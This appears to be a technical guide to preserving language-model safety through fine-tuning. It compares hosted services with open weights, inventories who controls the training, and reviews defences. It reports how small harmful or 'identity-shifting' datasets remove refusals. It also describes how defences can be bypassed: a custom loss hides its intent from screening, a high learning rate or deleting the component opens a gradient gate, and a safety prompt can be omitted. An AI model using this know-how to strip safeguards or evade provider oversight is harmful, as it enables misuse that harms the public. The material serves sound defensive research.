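# Hosted fine-tuning and open weights as threat models for safety preservation

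## Background: how fine-tuning weakens safety, and why control of the training matters

Safety preservation is the problem of keeping a language model's safety behaviour, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests, intact through later training. The developer is rarely the last to train a model. Businesses and researchers train it further on their own data, for example to give it a house style or a medical vocabulary. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and whether one works depends a good deal on who controls the training. Some work only if the model's provider runs the training, while others have to hold up in a model file that anyone can download and alter.

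### Safety training and fine-tuning

A language model predicts how a text continues, using billions of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer first sets these numbers by training the model on a vast body of writing, from which it learns a good deal that the developer would not want it to pass on. The developer then gives the model safety training, which may mean training it on written examples of refusals (supervised fine-tuning), rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or training it directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). After this, the model refuses most harmful requests, but much of what it would need to answer them is still in the weights.

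Fine-tuning uses the same machinery. The user supplies examples, each with a prompt and a wanted answer, and the training changes the weights so that the wanted answers become more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the safety-trained model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. In example $i$, $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), $u_i$ is the user's message, and $a_i$ is the desired answer. No term in the sum rewards the model for refusing, so its refusals survive only if the training happens not to disturb them.

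Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which saves memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, LoRA trains about 98,000 instead. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ to get an ordinary model of the original size. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These savings help both a provider with thousands of customers and a private person with little hardware.

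### The 2023 study and its successors

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning weakened safety in two models. Anyone could download the weights of the first, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI did not release the weights of the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers fine-tuned it through an API by uploading data and choosing the number of epochs (passes over the data).

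The study began from a threat model, a statement of who might cause the harm, what they want, what they can access and change, and how much they can spend. The attacker wanted to remove the model's refusals and could design the training data, but used the training algorithm that the vendor recommended or enforced. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. In each comparison, they used the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt cannot explain the differences.

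| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
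| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama-2. The models largely stopped refusing harmful test requests, and because none of those requests appeared in the training data, memorising the ten answers cannot explain the change. The identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. They taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its replies to innocent requests with a promise of obedience.

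Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, the kind a customer with no bad intent would use. Fine-tuning on them damaged safety less, but it did some damage in every case, and on Llama-2 higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse. Researchers now call fine-tuning "harmful" when the data remove safety behaviour, whether or not the user intended it, and "benign" when the data are ordinary task data.

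Both models are long out of date, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publishing, so the figures don't show what a service would let through today. The threat model is less dated. In the Llama-2 experiments, the attacker had the weights but trained the model much as an API customer would. Someone with the weights can do far more, so the Llama-2 figures are closer to a lower bound on what open weights allow than to an estimate of it.

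Later work still finds that fine-tuning weakens safety. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat this as an established trade-off. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports it after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it on newer Llama and Qwen models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

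Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples. Under full fine-tuning, the share of harmful test requests that the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Under LoRA, the share was 2.4%, no worse than before. But with 5,000 examples it reached 44.8% under LoRA, so LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it. The damage doesn't come only from a few bad examples, since the model still answered 52.7% of the harmful requests when it was trained on the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety.

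They argue that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of a harmful request mostly intact but disturbs the last stage of processing, where that recognition turns into a refusal. When they copied final-layer activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer feeds straight into the output and copying it is bound to transfer most of the behaviour. The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after the 100-example run, and for one safety-trained variant of the model, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.12% without changing the weights. The experiments cover only models of seven or eight billion parameters, so the explanation may not apply to much larger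 ones.

### Two settings and three kinds of user

If ten examples can repair the damage, the practical question is who will run the repair. In hosted fine-tuning, the user supplies data, and the provider trains the model and serves it without handing over the weights. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual account, in which the user controls only the data, though real services vary in the settings they expose. With open weights, the user has the parameters. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who is using it for what, but nobody can recall a downloaded file.

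| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The user supplies them; the provider can inspect, filter or add to them | The user decides |
| Training recipe (loss, optimizer, learning rate, steps, trainable parameters) | The provider decides, apart from any settings it exposes | The user decides |
| Safety check on the result | The provider can run one and refuse to serve the model | Happens only if the user runs one |
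| Resulting weights | The provider keeps them | The user keeps them and can pass them on |
| Later control | The provider can monitor use and withdraw the model | None |

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief from the same team as the 2023 study, describes the risk of closed models with a fine-tuning API as close to that of open models. However, the table shows several points where a provider can intervene and a publisher of weights cannot. How much these interventions help depends on the user.

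A careful user, such as a hospital adapting a model to answer patients' questions, wants to keep the model's refusals and has good reason to follow a recommended recipe, mix in safety examples and test the result. A careless user doesn't think about safety. Qi and colleagues imagine a team building a chatbot for high-school students that trusts the original model's safety and never checks whether the training has damaged it. Such a user won't make an effort to protect the refusals, but won't fight a protection that is already in place either. A hostile user wants the refusals gone and will try to get around any protection.

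The literature mostly makes one distinction, between deliberate and accidental harm. Huang and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional attackers, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious from accidental tampering. Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Neither scheme includes the careful user, who is not a source of harm. Yet many published methods are for that user, because they work only if the person doing the training chooses to apply them.

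A hosted provider can run the ten-example repair on every job, whatever the customer wants. With open weights, the careful user can run it themselves with the same result, and the careless user might too if common training software did it by default. For these two users, the settings differ in convenience and in how many people the repair reaches. The hostile user with the weights can skip the repair, or let it run and then fine-tune the model again. The same is true of every protection that needs a step during or after training. Hossain and colleagues therefore treat methods that act at those stages as tools mainly for commercial providers. They hold that only alignment-stage methods, which a developer applies before releasing the model or offering it for fine-tuning, remain relevant in both settings.

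A hostile user with the weights can also choose any training setup and make as many attempts as the budget allows. Hossain and colleagues imitate this by trying 40 training configurations for each pairing of attack and model and keeping the most damaging one that leaves the model useful. A hostile customer of a hosted service can be inventive with data, as the identity-shifting examples showed, but has to submit each attempt to a provider who may inspect it. Huang and colleagues point out that the provider has a reason to do so, because the harmful answers come from its own servers and it cannot easily disown them. They also consider customers who might poison a model to frame the company.

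### Measuring harm and capability together

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For a set $H$ of harmful requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ whose response the judge marks unsafe}}{|H|}$$

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that puts harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Many responses only translated the request back into English. The success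 rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts, and rates from different papers are often not comparable.

The StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a response gives useful help with a harmful request:

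$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A judging model records whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, so a response rated 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a rambling, unhelpful response. Souly and colleagues compared this scorer with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On the same scale, matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while their scorer was off by 0.01.

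Even a good harm score needs a capability benchmark beside it, because fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities while removing its refusals. The usual choices are MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions across many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues used had an attack success rate of 71.2%, but its MMLU score had dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful training run on Qwen3-8B, with no other condition, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state refuses little, but it is also a poor assistant for anyone planning harm. By contrast, Qi and colleagues noted in the 2024 conference version of their 2023 study that their fine-tuned models still performed well on ordinary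 tasks.

For this reason, Hossain and colleagues count only tampering that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value. That limit is a matter of judgement, and they found more harmful configurations when they relaxed it to 20%, so reports of harm scores should include the limit. Capability matters just as much when judging a defence, because a defence can lower the harm score by making the model worse at everything.

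## Step 1: list what the provider and the user each control

Several hosted fine-tuning services on sale in 2026 let the user control more than the data, contrary to the usual account. A control inventory is therefore useful before choosing or testing a method. This is a table for one particular service, with a row for each controllable factor that affects the outcome, showing who controls it.

### How to fill in the inventory

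The list should cover one service, base model, account type and date, because a change in any of them can change who controls what. It needs a row for each of ten items: the training data, the loss function, the optimizer, exposed settings such as epochs and learning rate, the number of jobs, access to losses or token probabilities, possession of the final weights, filters applied when the model is used, logging, and the power to withdraw the model. Each row should show who controls the item (provider, user or both) and the evidence for this, which may be a documentation page, a contract or a trial job.

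Two of these controls are easy to overlook. The number of jobs matters because an attacker needs only one to succeed. Losses and token probabilities matter because a user who can see the probability of a refusal after each training step can tell whether an attack is working without sending the model a harmful prompt.

A contract may also give the provider powers that it seldom uses. Thinking Machines Lab sells a training service called Tinker, and its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do. A defence that depends on monitoring needs evidence that monitoring actually happens. If there is no evidence either way, the cautious choice is to list monitoring as under the user's control.

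The table lists what the provider and the user each control for closed models at OpenAI and Microsoft, for Tinker, and for a plain weight release. The weight release is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model whose full weights Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026 (*Inkling*, 2026).

| Lever | Closed models at OpenAI and Microsoft | Tinker | Inkling's released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | User uploads a file; Microsoft checks it for harmful content | User; the company may review the data | User |
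| Loss | Provider, though users pick the grader in Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning | User | User |
| Optimizer | Provider | The company runs it with values the user sets | User |
| Exposed settings | At least the number of epochs (OpenAI, 2023) | Learning rate, number of steps and more; LoRA only | All |
| Number of jobs | Provider can limit them; none at OpenAI from 6 January 2027 | As many as the user pays for, unless the company suspends the account | As many as the user's hardware allows |
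| Losses or token probabilities | Microsoft shows responses and grades during reinforcement fine-tuning | User receives token probabilities during training | User can compute anything |
| Final weights | Provider keeps them | User can download them for the open models on offer | User has them |
| Filters at use | Provider can apply them | The company can apply them on its own servers only | Only if the user installs them |
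| Logging | Provider can log every request | The company can log activity on its own servers | None outside the user's control |
| Withdrawal | Provider can end access | The company can suspend an account but cannot recall a download | Impossible |

### Where users set part of the recipe

Even closed services have never given the provider control of every training setting. OpenAI's customers could already choose the number of epochs in 2023, and a defence tested at one epoch might well have failed at the ten that Qi and colleagues used for their identity-shifting examples.

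Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer more influence. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft lets the customer choose the type of grader, which gives them some control over what the training rewards. It also shows customers the intermediate prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint, so they can steer a job while it runs. This is meant to save honest customers money on failed jobs, but malicious customers get the same feedback.

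Microsoft keeps other levers for itself. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the company looks for harmful content both in the training data and in the outputs of the tuned model. Those are two separate points at which it can stop a job. (How often such checks succeed is a matter for Step 3.)

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI also offer hosted fine-tuning. Each carries models from several developers, and the settings users can change and the right to export weights can differ between models. Each inventory entry should therefore name the model as well as the platform.

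### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the 2023 study. It told developers on 7 May 2026 that organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. On 2 July it barred organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing tuned models will run only as long as their base models do. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will be able to use the result for little more than a week. Others have already shut down. A table that a user posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

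This harms research in two steps. From 6 January, nobody will be able to repeat a published training job through the self-serve platform. If a paper reported that a dataset removed GPT-4.1's refusals, other teams won't be able to check whether the result depended on a lucky run or on the screening OpenAI used that month. From 14 January, nobody will be able to send new prompts to the tuned models through the standard API either, so a study that tested 100 harmful requests can't be extended to more.

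Saved responses remain partly useful after the cut-off because another team can score them again with a better judge, which matters when judges' scores differ so much. Researchers who still have access should rerun their main comparisons before then and publish every response from the model before and after tuning, along with the exact model version, the settings, the dates and any jobs that OpenAI rejected. They should also keep a copy of the results outside OpenAI's evaluation platform, which was due to close on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

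There are a few ways around the shutdown, but none is dependable. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity for a retired model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure, and at one point announced extended support for tuned GPT-4o models, so a model could remain available there after OpenAI retires it. It's worth checking Azure's current dates before relying on this.

A researcher can also repeat an experiment on an open-weight model, provided the simulated attacker gets only the controls that an OpenAI customer had. That would show whether the same data weaken another model's refusals, but not whether OpenAI's screening would have caught the data, and claims about the screening are the ones that will become impossible to check.

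### What hosted fine-tuning remains

Companies still offer hosted fine-tuning. Microsoft charges by the token to train open-source models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. One customer, Co-Star Group, tuned a small Mistral model for home search. Thinking Machines Lab opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025, when it dropped the waiting list. Tinker started with 14 models, and the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports more than 20 additions, including models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as well as GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family.

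Many of these base models are public, which limits what a hosted defence can achieve. When OpenAI screened jobs for GPT-4.1, it was guarding a model that customers could not get anywhere else, but a hostile customer whose Qwen job is rejected can download the same model and train it on rented hardware. Screening jobs for a public model still keeps harmful models off the provider's servers, protects careless users, and deters hostile users who lack the skill or patience to do the training themselves. But it can't keep a dangerous capability from determined users. The inventory therefore needs an eleventh row recording whether anyone can download the base model.

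### Training loops that the user writes

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation describes an unusual division of work, in which the customer writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer and the company does the heavy computation on its own machines. The loop calls four main functions, which compute gradients (the directions in which to change the weights), update the weights, generate text from the model and save its state. The company promises to run "the exact computation you specified".

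The customer can pick a standard loss or write a new one. The workings of the second option, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* page sets out, matter for safety because the customer's loss function never leaves the customer's computer. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the training text, and let $L(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n)$ be the customer's loss. Tinker first sends the values $\ell_t$ to the customer. The customer's machine works out how the loss responds to each of them,

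$$g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t},$$

and returns only these numbers. The company's machines then hold every $g_t$ fixed and take the gradient of a simple weighted sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_t g_t\,\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L .$$

By the chain rule, this is exactly the gradient of the customer's loss. The extra pass raises the computation by half and can triple the running time, which is a small overhead for being able to train on any differentiable function of the token probabilities.

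The provider sees the text and a list of weights, and has to infer the user's purpose. The sign of a weight determines whether training makes a token more or less probable, so a dataset of polite refusals could be used to strengthen refusals or to suppress them. The provider can't determine which by checking only the text. Most published work on screening assumes the standard loss, which trains the model to imitate every example in the file.

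User-written loops are also hard to combine with defences that alter the training run. A provider could add a safety term to each update, since the updates run on its own hardware, but it would then not be running the computation the customer specified. Tinker does control one part of the recipe, since it trains only LoRA adapters.

Fireworks AI offers a service similar to Tinker. In its sample code, the customer supplies a loss function and sets the learning rate, weight decay and the other optimizer settings. The code uses the same function names as Tinker, so an attack script written for one service might need little change to run on the other.

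### Hosted training with downloadable weights

Tinker's customers can also download what they have trained and run it elsewhere. When the base model is public, they need only the LoRA adapter to reconstruct the full tuned model on their own hardware. Tinker's restriction to LoRA no longer applies there, so they can then train every weight.

Whether customers may download weights depends on the model. Thinking Machines Lab's terms of January 2026 allow it for certain open models the company specifies, but not for the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Inkling's weights have since become public, but under this clause the company could still offer a future model that customers could train with their own loss but not download. The same service would then fit the hosted threat model for one model and the open-weight threat model for another. The terms also give departing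 customers 30 days to export stored weights, unless the company ended the contract over a breach.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats hosted fine-tuning as a more cautious stage than release. It calls a weight release irreversible and proposes monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning as options for widening access in stages. This reasoning is sound as long as the weights stay on the provider's servers. If customers can export a tuned model during the hosted stage, the first export already releases the weights to that customer and to anyone they share the file with.

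Once a user has downloaded the weights, the provider's only remaining control is its written terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users from removing a model's safeguards to do anything else the policy prohibits. This may deter a business that fears a lawsuit, but it doesn't technically prevent anyone from removing the safeguards, and the company can't see violations on a private machine.

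Fine-tuning is also taking less human labour. In November 2026 the company announced Inkling 2 Small and planned to publish its weights a week later. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reported a company demonstration in which the model fine-tuned a small Qwen model by itself (*前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, 2026). It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own errors in 4 hours 17 minutes, for $426. The task was legitimate, but the "number of jobs" row for open weights should no longer assume that a skilled person must supervise each attempt.

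### Weight releases with a protected part

Some researchers hope to publish a model while keeping a small part of it outside the user's control. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) proposes one version of this, called a partially protected open-weight release. Users can train most of the weights with their own data, optimizer and software, but a small component that matters for safety stays fixed. The developer might encrypt that component, for example, or merge it with neighbouring parts of the model.

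The component is a gate placed after the network's last layer. During training, the error at the output produces a gradient, which passes backwards through the layers and determines how each one changes. The gate is meant to cut off the gradient whenever an example is harmful, so that the model learns nothing from it.

Its main part is what the paper calls a cubic layer. If $h$ is the row of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model, the layer outputs

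$$O(h) = (hWh^{\mathsf T})\,h,$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. The bracket is a single number, $s$, so the layer only stretches or shrinks $h$. Every term in the layer's gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^{\mathsf T}$. The developer collects harmful examples, finds directions that their representations barely use, and builds $W$ from those directions, so that $hW$ is close to zero for harmful examples and larger for others. The gradient from a harmful example then almost vanishes. A second part undoes the stretching. Writing $y = sh$ for the layer's output, $yWy^{\mathsf T} = s^3$, so

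$$h = y\,(yWy^{\mathsf T})^{-1/3}$$

recovers the original values, and the model's answers stay the same.

The two parts cancel wherever the inverse exists, so $h$ passes through them unchanged. The gradient does too, because the second part restores what the first shrank. In the experiments, the blocking comes from an explicit rule in the training code that sets the gradient to zero if the ratio $\lVert hW\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. A user who writes their own training code can leave this rule out.

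Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component, reasoning that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also limit the attacker to supervised fine-tuning with about 100 harmful examples and one 80-gigabyte GPU. Within those limits, they attack two models using three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and harmful dataset | Attack success without the gate, before and after | Attack success with the gate, before and after | Safe examples the gate lets through |
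|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% → 55% | 4% → 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% → 29% | 5% → 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% → 21.5% | 7% → 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% → 74% | 1% → 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% → 37% | 4% → 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% → 78% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 69% |

The set-up nearly guarantees these striking results. The developer's reference set covered the attacker's training examples, and the threshold was high enough to block everything in that set. The attack trained only the last five layers, which all lie below the gate, so they had almost nothing to learn from once every harmful gradient was cut off. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed when the developer already holds the attacker's data. The last column shows that honest users would lose up to 31% of their safe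 training examples on the hardest dataset.

A further test on Qwen3-14B used training data that the developer had not anticipated. At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00004, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples, although at 0.00004 it let through only 59% of the safe ones. At 0.0003, the gate failed within a few checkpoints and blocked none of the harmful examples. The paper describes the training data in one place as including some harmful examples and in another as benign. The result is damaging in either case, because the paper's own threat model lets the attacker set the learning rate. If the data were benign, an attacker could open the gate with harmless training and then train on harmful examples.

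The assumption about removal matters even more. If a gate leaves the model's answers unchanged, an attacker who can find where it begins and ends can delete it without losing anything. Huang and colleagues suggest training a single block to perform the functions of both the inverse and the layer after it, so that the gate can't be cut out cleanly, but they describe their attempt as preliminary. Until somebody measures what an attacker loses by removing the gate, the "possession of the final weights" row for such a release should read "user", with a note of which component the developer hopes to protect.

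### Classifying mixed cases

The inventory may place a service somewhere between hosted fine-tuning and open weights, but the threat model for a given step of an attack can usually be precise. Once a user can download the weights, every later step has to be assessed as open-weight. The same applies if the user can download an intermediate checkpoint, or a LoRA adapter for a public base model.

The steps before the download still count as hosted. If Tinker's operator refuses a dataset, that job produces no tuned model, so the refusal is a real obstacle on that route. After the download, neither a filter on the operator's servers nor an account suspension affects the user's copy.

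If the weights never leave the provider, the setting is hosted, but the tests should still let the attacker choose the worst value for everything the user controls. If the user writes the training loop for a closed model, the attacker should be able to use any loss and any learning rate, while the provider can still keep logs and stop serving the model. A release with a protected part needs full open-weight testing, including attempts to remove that part.

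## Step 2: identify the methods that work only while the provider runs the training

Most safety-preservation methods depend on the provider controlling the training. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists 38 defences against harmful fine-tuning, and about two thirds of these act during or after the user's training run.

### Three stages and a sorting question

Researchers usually group methods by when they act. Alignment-stage methods act before the user fine-tunes the model, fine-tuning-stage methods change the user's training run, and post-tuning methods repair or check the model afterwards. The stage affects which attacks a method can stop. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their tests that defences from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

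One test of whether the user can switch a method off is whether it would still run if the user owned the training script. This is more direct than going by the method's stage, which doesn't settle the question. Hardening the weights before release passes the test because the developer finishes that work before the user starts (Step 5 covers whether the hardening lasts). If the method consists of skipping certain layers during training, it fails, since the user can delete that line of the script. A post-tuning repair happens after the script ends, so whether the user can skip it depends on who holds the saved weights.

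Hossain and colleagues write that fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning methods "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning." That is a good default, but the two groups differ on a service like Tinker, where the customer can leave out any fine-tuning-stage method but the company can still repair the finished model if it keeps the weights.

A provider with full control could simply repeat the original safety training after every job, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers don't. The safety dataset is usually large, so repeating the training for each customer costs too much, and it may also undo the customisation the customer wanted. The hosted-only methods try to get most of the benefit more cheaply.

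### Mixing safety examples into the user's data

The simplest method adds harmful requests with safe answers to the user's dataset, so that the model keeps practising refusals while it learns the new task. In effect, the provider minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \rho\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss on the user's examples, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the safety examples, and $\rho$ sets how much the safety examples count.

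In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a version of this called SafeInstr with several other methods. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples of SST2, a task that involves judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They replaced between 5% and 25% of the examples with harmful requests and harmful answers. Each defence that needed safety examples got 100. The harmful score is the share of responses to 1,000 harmful test prompts that a moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged as unsafe.

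| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 15% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Alternating between user data and safety data (Lisa) | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| Safety prompt added only when the model is in use (PTST) | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
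| Gradient surgery (SafeGrad) | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing did very well when 5% of the dataset was harmful and poorly when 25% was. This may be because the 100 safety examples outnumbered the 50 harmful ones at 5%, but not the 250 at 25%. A provider could add more safety examples, but it doesn't know in advance how many harmful ones a customer has submitted, and Huang and colleagues note that the extra training grows in proportion to the size of the user's dataset. They also report that safety examples may work better when they copy the format and prompting style of the user's task, which is easy to try.

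PTST depends on a different kind of control, because it works only while the provider writes the system prompt. The provider trains the model with a general system prompt and adds a safety prompt when customers use it. PTST beat plain mixing at the higher shares, but anyone running the model on their own machine can leave the safety prompt out.

### Gradient surgery

Mixing adds the two training signals together, so a strong harmful signal can outweigh the safety signal. Gradient surgery removes the part of the user's signal that works against safety before adding them. Let $g_{\text{user}}$ be the gradient of the loss on a batch of user data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient on a batch of safety data. If their dot product is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces the user gradient with

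$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

If there is no conflict, it leaves the user gradient alone. In either case, it then updates the weights with $g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the user gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the safety gradient is $(0, 1)$. The dot product is $2 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$, so they conflict. The safety gradient has length 1, and the formula gives

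$$(2,-1) - (-1)\,(0,1) = (2, 0).$$

The user's data still train the first weight on the user's task but no longer push the second weight in the unsafe direction. With $\rho = 1$, the final gradient is $(2, 1)$, which improves both task performance and safety.

The advantage over mixing is clearer when the conflict is larger. If the user gradient were $(2, -3)$, plain mixing would give $(2, -2)$ and make the model less safe, while surgery would still give $(2, 1)$. In general, the final gradient's dot product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ is at least $\rho\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$, so a small enough step always lowers the loss on that batch of safety examples. The guarantee is looser in practice because it covers only that batch and because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales the gradient before using it.

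On Gemma, surgery kept the harmful score between 3.3% and 4.4% at every share of harmful data, and task accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. This small loss is consistent with how little the two gradients conflicted. With 25% harmful data, their cosine similarity was only −0.05, so the projection removed a component about 5% as long as the user gradient. Even with only harmful data, the similarity was −0.16.

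Yi and colleagues also changed the safety loss. Training on written refusals tells the model only which word should come next. They instead compared the tuned model's probabilities for every possible next word with those of a frozen copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a safety example, $\theta_0$ is the frozen copy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With only ten safety examples, this version had a harmful score of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for surgery with written refusals.

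Surgery also uses more GPU resources. Measured as GPU memory multiplied by time, an ordinary job used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, surgery with written refusals used 14.4, and surgery with the frozen copy used 27.7. With 20% of the data harmful, their harmful scores were 54.1%, 11.7% and 4.4%, respectively. A provider short of computing power would probably choose surgery with written refusals.

The safety examples and the harmful training examples both came from an enriched version of the public BeaverTails dataset. A real provider would have to guess what an attacker might submit, so its results would probably be worse. The tests also stopped at 25% harmful data, and the attackers didn't try to evade the method.

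### Freezing safety-critical layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and several research teams have traced refusals to particular ones. This suggests leaving those layers out of the training. The provider multiplies each update by a mask:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(m \odot g_t).$$

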